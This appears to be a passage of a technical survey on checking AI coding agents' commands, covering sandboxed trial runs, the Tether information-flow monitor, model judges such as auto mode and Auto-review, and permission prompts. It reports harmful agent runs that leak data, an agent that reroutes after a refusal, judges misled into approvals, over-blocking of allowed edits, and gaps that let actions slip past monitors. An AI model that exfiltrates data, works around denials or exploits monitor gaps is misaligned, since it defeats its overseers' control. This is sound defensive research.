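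Liang and colleagues looked for a rule for when Alcatraz could merge without asking. Forbidding any overlap between the files used inside and outside would be safe but too strict. They found serializability, the standard rule for databases, too loose because it accepts any result that could have come from running the two sets of actions one after the other, in either order. If the trial edits a file and someone outside deletes it, serializability allows the result of running the trial first and the deletion second, but the user would approve an edited file and then find it gone.

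They therefore allow only one order, in which everything outside happens first and the trial happens all at once at the moment of the merge. For each file or folder x that the trial reads, let r(x) be the time of its first read in the trial, and m(x) the time of the last change to the real x. Alcatraz can merge automatically if

m(x) < r(x) for every x that the trial reads.

Editing a file also counts as reading it, unless the program empties the file first. In the website example, suppose the script runs at 10:00, a colleague changes one file at 10:05, and the user approves the merge at 10:10.

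| Colleague's change at 10:05 | Automatic merge? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| `index.html` | no | the merge would erase the colleague's edit |
| `style.css` | no | the script worked from the old version |
| `notes.txt` in another folder | yes | the script never read it |

After a conflict, the user can discard the changes, repeat the run or combine the versions by hand. Conflicts are common in files that many programs write to. When the researchers tested a web server upgrade while the old server kept running, both servers wrote to the same logs, so the researchers merged everything else. Alcatraz can settle some conflicts itself, for instance by keeping both sets of new lines when each version has only added to the end of a log.

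The rule guarantees the same result as running the command at the moment of the merge. Someone can still lose work, because a command that overwrites a whole file would also have destroyed the colleague's version at 10:10.

Lamprou and colleagues describe `try` as simply replacing the real file with the new one when it merges. Changes during the run are also a problem, because `try` uses the live disk as its lower layer and other programs keep writing to it. According to Brown's documentation, the underlying files must not be changed while OverlayFS is using them. If they are, the behaviour is undefined, though OverlayFS will not crash.

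### What one run leaves open

By default, `try` lets network traffic through, so discarding the layer doesn't recall an email sent during the trial run. The user can switch the network off, but then a package installer can't download anything. Alcatraz allowed connections only to services that return information without changing anything, or to a substitute that the user had set up. Liang and colleagues also suggest a proxy that accepts outgoing email and delivers it only after the merge. This fails if the program needs a reply before it can continue.

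Local services cause a similar problem. If a program in a trial run can reach a database server, the server applies the program's changes to its real data, because the server runs outside the layer. If the program can't reach the server, it may stop early, and the trial then shows what the command does without a database. Liang and colleagues had to redirect their web server to a different port to test it, because the old server was still using the usual one.

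A trial run is also accurate only for the path it followed, from one state of the machine at one time. If someone tries out the Steam script by its full path, the list shows only the deletion of the Steam folder. If they start the same script from inside its own folder the next day, it deletes everything it can.

This matters a great deal if the system discards the observed changes and repeats the command on the real files, as `maybe` offers to do. By then a server may supply a newer version of a download, or a script that deletes files older than 30 days may find more of them. Liang and colleagues advise users to keep running a program in isolation and never to trust it because it behaved well there. The problem is smaller if the system merges the changes, because the command doesn't run again, but a merged file can still have effects later. If the run installed a program, the observed changes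 show that it was installed, but its first real use needs a separate check.

Finally, a trial takes as long as running the command itself. The complete list of changes from an eight-hour computation is available only after eight hours, and rejecting them wastes the whole run. If the user accepts them, the trial adds little overhead. One user of `try` ran a machine-learning job this way, inspected the saved versions of the model and kept only the best one.

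### Judging the difference

A person or program still has to decide whether the observed changes are acceptable. Alcatraz and `try` leave this mainly to the user. An agent that asked for approval after every command would bring back the prompt fatigue that Anthropic measured, and a list of several thousand files is harder to review than one line of shell. `try` has an add-on that uses a language model to summarise the list and point out sensitive folders, but the summary can omit an important change.

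The reasons people gave for rejecting changes suggest that software could make many of these decisions. According to Lamprou and colleagues, users often discarded a run because it had written outside the expected folder or changed more files than they expected. For example, `chmod +x *` makes every file in a folder executable. A policy can specify a permitted folder and a maximum number of files, and a checker can test the upper layer against both limits.

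Other policies need more than the final difference, because reading a file leaves nothing in the upper layer. In one group of tests, a script that ran at each commit tried to append the system's list of user accounts to a project's `README.md`. The difference would show that `README.md` had changed, which is ordinary in a software project, but not that the script had read the account list. The researchers prevented the leak by hiding that list from the script, which required knowing in advance which file to protect. `try` can also record the files a command opens, in order, and Sistla and colleagues built Tether on this kind of layer and record. The method then needs a policy that covers the whole trace, with a rule for each kind of action a run might contain.

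## Enforcing a proved policy on observed effects

Tether checks what a command reads, writes and sends against a policy that takes earlier commands into account. Sistla and colleagues at Google DeepMind, Google and two American universities built it.

Tether handles each proposed command in five steps:

1. It runs the command on a disposable layer under `strace`, a program that lists every system call.
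2. A local proxy holds each outgoing network request.
3. A component called Isolate translates the system calls and requests into abstract actions, such as copying one file to another.
4. A monitor written in Lean compares each action with the policy.
5. If the policy permits every action, Tether merges the file changes. Otherwise it discards the layer and any request that the proxy still holds.

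The proxy often can't hold a request until the command ends, because many programs need a reply before they can continue. Tether therefore evaluates each request using the actions recorded so far. If it denies a later action, it can discard the command's file changes but can't recall a request it has already forwarded. Suppose a script uploads a report, saves a note that the upload is done, and then tries to edit a protected file. Tether discards the note along with the edit, so the agent may upload the report a second time.

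### Labels that follow the data

Tether's policies rely on information-flow control, which uses security labels to restrict where data may go after a program has read it. Dorothy Denning gave the idea its standard mathematical form in 1976.

In the policy that Sistla and colleagues tested, a label has two parts. One is secrecy, which runs from Public through Internal and Sensitive to Secret. The other is trustworthiness, which is either Trusted or Untrusted. The notation ℓ₁ ⊑ ℓ₂ means that label ℓ₁ is no more restrictive than ℓ₂ in either part. The join ℓ₁ ⊔ ℓ₂ takes the more restrictive value of each part:

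(Sensitive, Trusted) ⊔ (Public, Untrusted) = (Sensitive, Untrusted)

A document that combines a company's inventory with text from a stranger's web page would therefore be both sensitive and untrusted.

The monitor's state is a triple, S = ⟨T, P, σ⟩:

- T, the context taint, is the label of the agent's working memory, meaning the text that the model has received so far.
- P is the agent's privilege level, either User or Admin.
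- σ, the label map, gives a label to every file and network host. A file's contents can have a different label from its attributes, such as its size.

Someone has to choose the initial labels, which a policy assigns by pattern. For example, it might mark any path ending in `/id_rsa`, a common name for a login key, as Secret. In the experiments, a file that matched no pattern started as Public and Trusted, so a list of passwords with an unexpected name would have had no protection.

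Four rules show how actions change the state:

| Action | Change to the state |
|---|---|
| read file r | T becomes T ⊔ σ(r) |
| write to file r | σ(r) becomes σ(r) ⊔ T |
| copy file s to d | σ(d) becomes σ(s) ⊔ loc(d) |
| upload file s to host h | none |

Here loc(d) labels the location of the folder that contains d. Reading a file makes the context at least as restricted as the file. Writing to a file makes the file at least as restricted as the context, because the agent may be writing down something it has read. A write can't lower a file's label, since some of the old text may remain. A copy replaces the old contents, so copying a public template over a sensitive file can make that file public again. Copying also leaves T unchanged, because the data never passes through the model.

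### From system calls to eleven actions

Isolate uses eleven abstract actions to describe what any program does.

| Abstract action | Example |
|---|---|
| read | `cat notes.txt` prints a file |
| write | `echo done > log.txt` replaces an existing file |
| create | `mkdir out` makes a folder |
| delete | `rm a.txt` |
| copy | `cp a.txt b.txt` |
| concatenate | `cat a.txt b.txt > c.txt` combines two files |
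| receive | `curl` prints a web page |
| download | `curl -o page.html` saves a web page |
| send | a program sends a request without having read any local files |
| upload | a program sends a request after reading a local file |
| escalate privilege | `sudo` runs a command as the administrator |

Isolate chooses among these actions by keeping a list of the files each process has read. The list passes to other processes through pipes, so in `cat a.txt | sort > b.txt` Isolate connects `b.txt` to `a.txt` even though `sort` never opened `a.txt`. When a process changes an existing file, Isolate reports a write if the list is empty, a copy if it contains one file, and a concatenation if it contains several. When a process prints something, Isolate treats the contents of every file on that process's list as having reached the model.

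System calls do not reveal which bytes of the output came from which file, so these rules over-approximate. A script that reads the inventory and prints only "OK" still makes the context sensitive.

Isolate ignores the system files that almost every program reads as it starts, unless someone has modified them. It also groups standard system folders together, because listing the whole disk would otherwise produce hundreds of separate reads.

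### The same upload before and after a copy

Recall the company that lets an agent upload a status report but not its server inventory. In a simplified version of the policy, with only the secrecy part of each label, one rule is enough:

```
rule restrict_upload_exfil :
  on uploadNet(src, dest)
  if σ[src, content] ⊑ Public
  then allow else deny
```

At the start, `servers.csv` is Sensitive and `report.txt` is Public.

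| Command | Main system calls | Abstract action | Label of `report.txt` before | Verdict | Label of `report.txt` after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. `curl` sends `report.txt` | `openat`, `read`, `connect`, `sendto` | upload `report.txt` | Public | allow | Public |
| 2. `cp` copies `servers.csv` over `report.txt` | `openat`, `read`, `write` | copy `servers.csv` to `report.txt` | Public | allow | Sensitive |
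| 3. `curl` sends `report.txt` | `openat`, `read`, `connect`, `sendto` | upload `report.txt` | Sensitive | deny | Sensitive |

The inventory stays Sensitive throughout, the context taint stays Public, and the privilege level stays User. In step 2, the new label of `report.txt` is σ(`servers.csv`) ⊔ loc(`report.txt`) = Sensitive ⊔ Public = Sensitive. No rule covers copying, so the monitor allows it under the policy's default. Steps 1 and 3 produce the same action, but the monitor denies the upload in step 3 because Sensitive ⋢ Public, then discards the held request.

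The same rule works if the inventory passes through several temporary files first, because each copy keeps the label. Dogwood logs events but doesn't label files, so a precise policy would need a separate pattern for each possible number of copies. A broader Dogwood rule could forbid uploading anything written after the inventory was read, but that would also block a report copied from a public template. Tether allows that report because its label is still Public.

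### What the proofs cover

Sistla and colleagues proved four general properties of the policy language in Lean:

- If one rule denies an action, adding further rules that allow it doesn't change the verdict.
- A policy can require another policy, and nothing in the first can then permit an action that the second denies.
- The order in which rules appear makes no difference.
- A denied action leaves the state unchanged.

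These properties make it safer for several people to maintain a policy. A company could write a required policy about customer data, and a project team could add its own rules without weakening the company's. However, the four properties also hold for a policy that allows everything, so proofs about a particular policy are still necessary.

The researchers proved that their 24-rule test policy has seven invariants, meaning properties that hold after every permitted sequence of actions, however long.

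| Invariant | What it guarantees |
|---|---|
| No secret access | If the context starts without Secret data, Secret data never enters it. |
| No tainted escalation | An agent whose context contains Sensitive, Secret or Untrusted data cannot gain privileges. |
| System integrity | The agent cannot change protected system paths, apart from listed exemptions. |
| No tainted protected edits | Once its context contains Sensitive, Secret or Untrusted data, the agent cannot change any protected path except caches. |
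| No exfiltration | Secret data stays on local hosts, and Sensitive data reaches only those and the application's own services. |
| Host blocklist | No data goes to a host on the blocklist. |
| Host allowlist | If a task lists its permitted hosts, the agent can use only those, local hosts and the application's services. |

The first invariant shows how such a proof works. Suppose the secrecy part of T is at most Sensitive. Only two actions can change T, reading a file and receiving data from the network, and the policy permits either one only if the source is at most Sensitive. The join of two labels that are at most Sensitive is also at most Sensitive, so the condition still holds after a permitted action. A denied action changes nothing, so the condition holds after any number of actions. The full theorem also covers chains of copies, so its proof must also show that each copy of a secret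 keeps its label.

A language model wrote the proofs, but this does not make them less reliable, because Lean checks every step and rejects invalid proofs. A person still has to confirm that the theorem states the intended property. If a proof attempt fails, the model searches for a sequence of permitted actions that breaks the invariant, which would show the policy's author what to fix.

None of the seven invariants protects an ordinary project file from deletion. The test policy permits deleting any path that isn't on its list of protected paths, and the published examples on that list are system files such as `/etc/passwd`. With this policy, Tether would let an agent run `rm -r src`, or delete the user's home folder, unless somebody had added those folders to the list. The language can easily express a stricter rule:

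```
set BuildFiles := ["build/*"]
rule only_build_files : on delete(target)
  if target ∈ BuildFiles
  then allow else deny "outside build"
```

Isolate reports a rename as a copy followed by a deletion, so this made-up rule would also stop `mv` from renaming any file outside `build`. A rule against overwriting files, which might have prevented the Gemini CLI accident, is harder to write. Conditions in the language can compare labels and look up names in lists, but they can't test whether the destination of a copy already exists.

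The invariants are also limited in what they can establish about secrecy. In *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025) distinguish explicit flows, in which data moves from one place to another, from implicit flows, in which an observer learns something from the agent's choices. For example, an agent that has read a salary file might call its tools in a different order depending on the figures. They argue that preventing all implicit flows would be too restrictive, because it would essentially rule out any tool that might write public data after the agent might have read a secret. The absence of both kinds of flow is a hyperproperty, which Sistla and colleagues acknowledge Tether cannot guarantee precisely.

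### Testing the translation into actions

Every proof assumes that its list of abstract actions is right. If Isolate missed the copy in step 2 of the example, `report.txt` would keep its Public label. The monitor would then apply the policy correctly, but to a false record, and allow the second upload.

Such mistakes are easy to make because a program can move data in many ways. It can read and write a file in small pieces, have the kernel transfer the data directly, or pass it through a chain of other programs. Isolate has to recognise all of these as the same kind of flow.

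Sistla and colleagues used fuzzing to look for mistakes. Each test generated a random plan, such as "copy A to B, add C to B, then upload B", and checked it in two ways. In the first, the monitor received the plan directly as a list of abstract actions, which gave the correct verdict and final labels. In the second, the fuzzer chose a random shell command or system call for each step and ran the resulting script under Isolate, and the monitor judged the actions Isolate reported. If the two verdicts or the two sets of labels differed, Isolate might have mistranslated something.

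This testing helped the researchers find and fix bugs in Isolate. It also checks the whole path from a shell script to a verdict, which is more than the proofs do. But a fuzzer tries only the mechanisms its developers included, so one they overlooked could be missing from both Isolate and the tests.

Other tracing tools have the same problem. *A Study of Kernel Telemetry Options for Security-Oriented Provenance* (Houssel, Levillain and colleagues, 2026) examined eight systems that record how programs and files affect each other, along with five general tools that could supply such records. None of them verified that the events it recorded were enough to reconstruct every flow, whereas Tether was at least tested for omissions.

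### Results on recorded runs

To measure Tether's error rates, Sistla and colleagues replayed recordings of harmless and harmful agent runs from two collections, MonitoringBenchHonest and LinuxArena. In every run an agent worked on an ordinary task, and in the harmful runs it also pursued a harmful goal. The researchers rebuilt each task's environment inside Tether and repeated the agent's commands one at a time.

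Tether blocked all 344 harmful runs within its scope and 74 of the 1,590 harmless ones (4.7%). The harmless runs fall into three groups:

| Cause | Runs blocked |
|---|---|
| The agent edited a protected file that the task hadn't asked it to change | 50 |
| A command such as `grep -r` read files marked Secret or Sensitive | 17 |
| The agent contacted a host that the task hadn't listed | 7 |

Many people would not call the first group mistakes. A user may well want to know if an agent changes `/etc/passwd`, the system's list of accounts, without being asked. But some of these edits were part of installing a package, and others tested whether the agent had permission to edit the file. Sistla and colleagues suggest that Tether could prompt the user in such cases. The same applies to the unlisted hosts.

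The 17 runs involving `grep` are harder to fix. `grep -r TODO /` searches every file on the disk for the word "TODO", so it opens any password files too. The output might contain nothing secret, but the system calls show only that `grep` read those files. Isolate therefore has to treat their contents as having reached the model, and the monitor then blocks further actions. The researchers call this a fundamental limitation of monitoring system calls.

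As with CARE, most of Tether's alarms could still be false. If 1% of runs within its scope were harmful and it caught them all, about 82% of the runs it blocked would be harmless.

Replaying recorded runs also leaves out the agent's reaction to a denial. A live agent might find an acceptable way to finish its task, or it might give up. The number of tasks that would have failed therefore can't be inferred from the 74 blocked runs.

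### A model judge on the same runs

For the comparison with Claude Code's Auto Mode, Sistla and colleagues used the same runs and tested an open-source implementation with and without Tether's policy and the lists for each task.

| Collection | Checker | Harmful runs blocked | Harmless runs blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| MonitoringBenchHonest | Tether | 199 of 199 (100%) | 5 of 218 (2.3%) |
| | Auto Mode | 173 of 199 (86.9%) | 77 of 218 (35.3%) |
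| | Auto Mode with the policy | 164 of 199 (82.4%) | 32 of 218 (14.7%) |
| LinuxArena | Tether | 145 of 145 (100%) | 69 of 1,372 (5.0%) |
| | Auto Mode | 142 of 145 (97.9%) | 78 of 1,372 (5.7%) |
| | Auto Mode with the policy | 143 of 145 (98.6%) | 23 of 1,372 (1.7%) |
| Both | Tether | 344 of 344 (100%) | 74 of 1,590 (4.7%) |
| | Auto Mode | 315 of 344 (91.6%) | 155 of 1,590 (9.7%) |
| | Auto Mode with the policy | 307 of 344 (89.2%) | 55 of 1,590 (3.5%) |

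With its default rules, Auto Mode often blocked file edits that the task description explicitly allowed. The written policy reduced these false alarms, but the judge applied it inconsistently and let through some requests to hosts outside the permitted list. The judge could also give different verdicts on the same run, whereas Tether's monitor always gives the same verdict for the same state and action.

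The totals combine collections with very different results. On LinuxArena, Auto Mode with the policy missed two of 145 harmful runs and blocked a third as many harmless ones as Tether did. Tether missed none, but a difference of two is too small to show that it detects more there. Most of Tether's detection advantage comes from MonitoringBenchHonest, where the judge missed 35 harmful runs even with the policy.

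These rates are not directly comparable with the 0.4% false-positive rate that Anthropic reported for auto mode, which is measured per action. If every action had an independent 0.4% chance of being blocked, about one in ten harmless runs of 25 actions would contain at least one block.

The comparison also favours Tether because it includes only runs that Tether can model. A judge that receives the user's request might catch some of the harmful edits outside Tether's scope, but these results don't measure that.

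### How the scope and policy were chosen

The 100% detection rate applies only to runs that the researchers could replay from beginning to end, imitating any external services the run used. Every action had to run in the foreground, appear in the trace and have a meaning that Tether models. The researchers also excluded attacks that break no rule about data flow or system access.

Sistla and colleagues state these conditions openly, but the conditions limit what the result shows. A harmful run that no data-flow rule could catch is outside the scope, so it does not count as a miss. The result is therefore evidence that the tracing and the policy work together on the kinds of harm they were built for, but it gives little indication of what share of all harmful runs Tether would stop.

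The researchers also analysed the runs outside this scope that they could replay faithfully. Of these, 28.2% in MonitoringBenchHonest and 22.1% in LinuxArena depend on content that no formal monitor can judge. The researchers' stricter policy, which forbids background processes and database access, could intercept another 36.3% and 71.5% respectively. If these percentages have the same base, 35.5% and 6.4% remain unaccounted for. The researchers give no false-positive rate for the stricter policy, which would also block ordinary work such as starting a web server to test a page.

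The false-positive rate could also be higher on new tasks, because the researchers refined the main policy on the benchmark runs and report no test on runs they hadn't used for this. A language model proposed a policy, the researchers ran it on the recorded runs, and the model revised it until it satisfied the seven invariants without blocking too many harmless runs. The researchers set the labels and permitted hosts for each task from its description, without using information about the harmful goals.

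The harmful MonitoringBenchHonest runs also come from only four goals, so many of them resemble each other. With no misses in 344 runs, the 95% confidence interval for the miss rate would be roughly 0% to 1.1% if the runs were independent, but their similarity makes that interval too narrow.

Using Tether elsewhere would mean repeating much of this work. The shared rules need a list of sensitive files, protected paths and permitted hosts for each environment. Sistla and colleagues point out that practical policies for SELinux, an access-control system for Linux, took around five years to develop.

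### Background processes, encryption and the cost of tracing

`strace` stops recording when the foreground command ends, but a command can leave other processes running. Isolate pauses these processes, then resumes or ends them depending on the verdict. The trace does not include anything they do after being resumed, so a cautious policy has to forbid leaving processes running at all.

*Agent-Warden* (Cui, Gu and colleagues, 2026) describes a tracer that could help. It uses eBPF, a Linux feature that runs small, pre-checked programs inside the kernel. When one of the agent's processes writes to a file, the tracer marks the file. It also marks any process that later reads the file, even if the agent didn't start that process. However, the tracer follows only processes and ordinary files, not network traffic, and it records events without blocking them.

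A database server may hold public and secret rows in the same file, so a single label for the file can't distinguish them.

Encryption hides the content of most web traffic from the proxy. In the experiments, Isolate decrypted this traffic only for the imitation services the researchers had set up. It could decrypt real traffic if the proxy ended each encrypted connection and opened a new one to the server, but the agent's programs would have to trust the proxy. Encryption affects label-based rules less, because Isolate infers an upload mainly from the files a process has read before sending data.

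Some ways of transferring data bypass the ordinary read and write calls. Tether currently blocks them, which is safe but can stop harmless programs that use them for speed.

Tracing also takes time. Sistla and colleagues report that `strace` slowed their experiments significantly but give no figure. Houssel and colleagues consider this kind of tracing inefficient because the machine has to keep switching between the kernel and the tracing program. They measured eBPF, a faster alternative. Recording both a request and the kernel's decision on it increased processor time by 7% to 13% in a test that wrote many files, and by 1% to 2% in tests with many network connections or new processes. Cui and colleagues report overheads of 0.2% to 3.5% for Agent-Warden.

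A faster tracer may not be a suitable replacement. Houssel and colleagues ran five complete recording systems, and the four that build a graph of events lost 90% to 100% of their records in most tests. The fifth lost none, but it produces only a raw list of system calls. Someone investigating a past break-in may be able to tolerate missing records, but in Tether a single lost record could leave a sensitive file with a public label.

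### When the context taint only rises

In the running example, the agent copies the inventory without looking at it. If it instead printed `servers.csv` to check for duplicate entries, the context taint would rise to Sensitive, and none of Tether's eleven actions could lower it. The full policy checks the context as well as the file, so it would then block every upload to an outside site, even of a report unrelated to the inventory.

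This effect is called label creep. Costa and colleagues reduce it in an agent called Fides, which stores restricted data in a variable and gives the model only the variable's name. Fides can forward three emails as a chat message without its main model ever reading them. A shell agent can similarly use `cp` to copy a file without reading it, but it can't check an inventory for duplicates without learning something about the contents.

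Another approach is to divide the work among several agents, each with its own context. In *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026) simulated this with labels that could only rise, and measured the share of tool calls that involved highly sensitive data. The share fell when they used more agents or gave all the sensitive tools to particular agents. It also fell when agents could communicate directly, because otherwise the agents relaying messages picked up the labels too. But direct communication creates more links to monitor. Five agents that can all reach each other have 10 links, and 20 agents have 190. Even the best arrangements could not reliably prevent the loss, so the researchers argue for developing declassification, or controlled ways to lower a label.

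Tether's language could include a declassification action, which lowers a label, but Sistla and colleagues left it out because their policy didn't need it. Somebody would have to decide when lowering a label is safe. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) argues that a policy must authorise any such relaxation. It also raises the question of how finely to label a model's context, which mixes text from many sources. Tether uses one label for the whole context.

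A finer method would keep only the labels of inputs that influenced an action. *Sightline* (2026) estimates which inputs did. For an agent based on Qwen3-8B, it removed 50.0% of the label creep, but in 3.9% of episodes it dropped a label that the data should have kept. This approach therefore gives up some of the certainty that made labels attractive.

The initial labels can be uncertain too, for example if a classifier decides which documents contain personal data. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta et al., 2026), by a group that overlaps with Tether's, proposes carrying the probabilities through the policy. In one example, an agent wants to send text based on two messages, one with a 45% chance of revealing confidential information and the other with a 25% chance. A monitor that ignores any probability below 50% would treat both messages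 as safe. If the two chances were independent, the probability that at least one message is confidential would be 1 − 0.55 × 0.75, or about 59%. Without assuming independence, it could be as high as 70%.

Their method computes an upper limit that holds however the probabilities are related, and the monitor blocks the action if this limit exceeds a threshold. The guarantee depends on accurate error rates for the classifier. It also assumes that an attacker can't make the classifier fail more often, which is hard to ensure when the classifier reads text from strangers.

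## What to do with commands that cannot be decided

No checker or monitor reaches a correct verdict on every command, so the harness needs a way to handle commands that can't be decided, such as `npm test`. It can accept only requests that are easier to check, refuse the command, ask a person or a model judge, or run the command where it can do only limited damage.

### Narrowing the language

A harness can avoid many of the difficulties of shell text by not accepting any. Instead, the agent supplies a program's name and a list of arguments, as in `exec("npm", ["test"])`, an example from Cloudflare's *Agents have their own computers with Sandboxes GA*. Here is a made-up request in both forms, from an agent that wants to save every line containing "TODO":

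```
Shell text:      grep TODO src/*.js > todo.txt

Argument list:   program     grep
                 arguments   TODO, src/cart.js, src/login.js
                 output      todo.txt
```

A checker given the shell text has to work out what the shell will do with `*` and `>`. With the argument list, the harness passes the words to `grep` unchanged, so the checker and the program receive the same words, and a space or semicolon in a file name is just another character.

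The agent has to list the folder first, however, because without a shell `grep` would look for a file literally called `src/*.js`. Pipelines, loops and variables are also unavailable, and existing bash scripts can't run. The agent can replace a short pipeline with several calls, but passing ten thousand file names through the model would be slow. The agent might write a Python script instead, which brings back the problem of predicting what a program will do.

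The list of permitted programs therefore has to exclude interpreters, including the shell. In an example from Cloudflare's *Sandbox*, the argument list starts with `bash`, followed by the model's text, so the model can again use the whole shell language. That is reasonable here because the command runs in a separate virtual machine without Internet access, but the argument list itself provides no protection.

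A harness can supply a built-in shell that keeps the familiar syntax but runs only a fixed set of commands. The same program parses and executes each line, so no second parser can interpret it differently. *A virtual shell for AI agents* describes a shell that never starts another program, and Strands Agents' *Strands Shell quickstart* shows how to give an agent a shell bound to a single folder. A shell that can't start other programs can't run a compiler or a project's tests, which rules out much of a coding agent's work. *safecmd* is less restrictive because it passes approved lines to the real shell, but its parser and that shell may interpret a line differently.

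AWS combined built-in interpreters with a kernel sandbox in Strands Box, a developer preview for Macs. Help Net Security's *Strands Box* (2026) describes four checkpoints: a shell interpreter, a Python interpreter, a broker for external tools and a gateway for network traffic. Each checks actions against a Dogwood policy. The kernel sandbox is meant to prevent actions from bypassing these checkpoints.

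All four checkpoints write to one history, so a rule can block web requests after the agent has read a file of customer data, whether through a shell command or a Python script. The earlier Dogwood rule about secrets covered only calls to `upload`.

Strands Box can also keep API keys away from the agent. The agent holds a placeholder, which the gateway replaces with the real key in outgoing requests. If the agent prints its settings while debugging, the output contains only the placeholder.

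The policy doesn't cover files that the user has granted the agent direct access to. The operating system enforces that grant, but reads and writes to these files never reach the policy engine or its history. A rule about customer data would therefore miss a customer file if the user had granted direct access to it.

The interpreters also add to the code that must be correct. Marc Brooker of AWS acknowledges that a bug in them could let an action bypass the policy. AWS has tested and fuzzed this code, but Anderson required a reference monitor to be small enough to analyse completely.

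### Refusing and letting the agent rephrase

Refusal works when the agent has another way to do the job. If a checker can't analyse a Python script that renames three files, the agent can propose three `mv` commands that the checker has specifications for. Explaining the refusal helps the agent choose an alternative. In one of AWS's examples, an agent is allowed to post to Slack three times in ten minutes, and the error for a fourth post names the rule, so the agent can wait before trying again.

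The effect on task completion depends on how often the checker refuses. CARE's rare refusals made almost no difference, while Granite Guardian's frequent ones reduced the number of completed tasks. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI's Codex finds an acceptable alternative after more than half of its model judge's denials. This judge also refuses very few actions. A checker that refused every script it couldn't analyse would block `npm test`, and the agent would have no substitute, because testing a project means running its code.

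After a refusal, the agent may also try a worse way to reach the same goal. Anthropic describes a case where an upload to an internal drive failed and Claude then tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site. Auto mode, Claude Code's model judge, blocked the second attempt. The upload had failed for technical reasons, but an agent can react to a refusal in the same way.

When Codex denies a command, it also instructs the agent not to pursue the same outcome through a workaround, according to OpenAI's *Auto-review*. The agent may continue only with a materially safer alternative, and otherwise must stop and ask. Claude Code gives a similar instruction.

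An agent can ignore an instruction, so both systems also count denials. Claude Code hands over to a person after three denials in a row or 20 in a session, and ends the process if nobody is there to ask. Codex interrupts the agent's turn after three denials in a row or ten among the last 50 reviews. At auto mode's reported false-positive rate of 0.4% per action, an agent would take about 5,000 harmless actions to accumulate 20 false alarms. The limits should therefore mostly affect agents that keep repeating a refused action. They don't help if the agent finds a harmful alternative that the judge allows, because only denials are counted.

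### Asking a person

Anthropic reported in March 2026 that users approved 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts, compared with the 97% it reported in August. High approval rates alone don't show that people are careless, because a perfectly attentive reviewer would also approve 97% of prompts if 97% were for harmless commands. Better evidence of carelessness is how rarely Anthropic's paid testers refused a clearly dangerous command.

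People respond differently when asked to approve a plan. Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents. A plan is easier to understand than a shell command, although many of these rejections may mean that the user wanted something else.

Frequent permission prompts also lead people to switch the check off. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in the mode that bypasses these prompts. By June 2026, nearly half of the active command-line users had written a rule allowing some shell commands, and many of these rules allow anything run through an interpreter such as `python`. Trębacz and colleagues found the same kind of rule among a sizable minority of Codex users inside OpenAI. A system that prompts for every command can therefore end up checking less than one that prompts rarely.

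A person's answer is most useful when it depends on something only that person knows, such as whether a new version is ready for customers. The question should describe the command's effect. "Delete 412 files in `src`?" is easier to judge than the script that would delete them, and a trial run can provide the file count. Anthropic's experiment didn't test questions of this kind.

### Asking a model judge

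Anthropic introduced auto mode in March 2026, and OpenAI released Auto-review for Codex the following month. Both use a separate model call to examine actions, but they differ in which actions they examine.

In auto mode, fixed rules allow actions such as reading and searching files, and edits inside the project go ahead without a model checking them. Most other actions go to the judge, including any shell command that no rule decides. Codex's judge reviews only requests that would otherwise need a person's approval, mainly requests to cross the sandbox boundary.

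Trębacz and colleagues illustrate the effect with a snapshot of 10,000 actions inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed within the sandbox. The other 720, each of which would have caused an interruption under manual approval, went to the judge, which approved 713. After the seven denials, the agent found a safer way to continue four times and stopped to ask the user three times.

The judges also receive different information.

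| | Auto mode | Auto-review |
|---|---|---|
| User's messages | yes | yes |
| Agent's earlier tool calls | yes | relevant ones |
| Agent's explanations | no | those shown to the user |
| Output of earlier tools | no | relevant parts |
| Further facts | some supplied by Claude Code, such as unsaved work in git | the judge can make read-only checks, but rarely does |

Anthropic leaves out the agent's explanations so that they can't sway the judge toward a bad decision. It leaves out tool output because planted instructions usually arrive that way. In its tests, adding both made the judge worse at catching actions that went beyond the user's request. But if the agent cancels a job called `abc123`, the judge's input doesn't show whether that name came from a search or the agent made it up. OpenAI's judge can often trace the name, but only by reading text that a stranger may have written.

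Auto mode's judge works in two stages. The first gives a quick yes or no, with instructions to block when in doubt. If it blocks, the second reasons through the same input before deciding.

| Auto mode | Harmless real actions blocked | Dangerous real actions missed | Synthetic data leaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes most of the false alarms but also lets through some dangerous actions that the first stage had stopped.

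OpenAI's judge denied 0.9% of requests that users had approved. It missed 9.7% of synthetic cases in which an agent exceeded its instructions, and 0.7% of synthetic prompt injections in three categories of attack. Across all categories, it missed 9.8% of injections, although Trębacz and colleagues say many of the additional cases were not serious.

These rates don't show which judge is better, because Anthropic's 17% comes from real actions and OpenAI's 9.7% comes from artificial ones. OpenAI also used people's approvals as its standard for harmless requests, but people approve nearly everything, so their approval is weak evidence that a request was harmless.

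A judge's main advantage over a formal rule is that it can compare an action with the user's request, but Anthropic found that most of the misses it examined came from errors in this comparison. The judge identified the action as dangerous but accepted weak evidence that the user had consented to it. For example, a request to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) doesn't authorise the agent to overwrite the project's shared history.

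An outside experiment tested this weakness with deliberately ambiguous requests. According to BestHub's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, auto mode failed to stop 115 of 142 actions that exceeded the user's authority (81%) and blocked 22 of 111 acceptable ones (20%). Among the kinds of actions that go to the judge, it still missed 70%. BestHub's account is second-hand, and the ambiguity of the requests makes these figures a poor estimate of error rates in ordinary work. They do suggest that knowing the request helps a judge less when the request is vague.

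In Anthropic's experiment, the judge blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands (89%), while paid testers refused 143. The testers had refused only six of the 116 commands that the judge allowed, so a routine permission prompt after the judge would have caught about 5% of its misses.

Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users weren't assigned to the modes at random, so differences in their work could explain some of the gap.

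Neither company offers a guarantee. A judge can also give different verdicts on the same run, as Sistla and colleagues observed with auto mode. Trębacz and colleagues report that testers misled Auto-review into approving some commands. They add that a deceptive model could act within the sandbox, where the judge never checks its actions.

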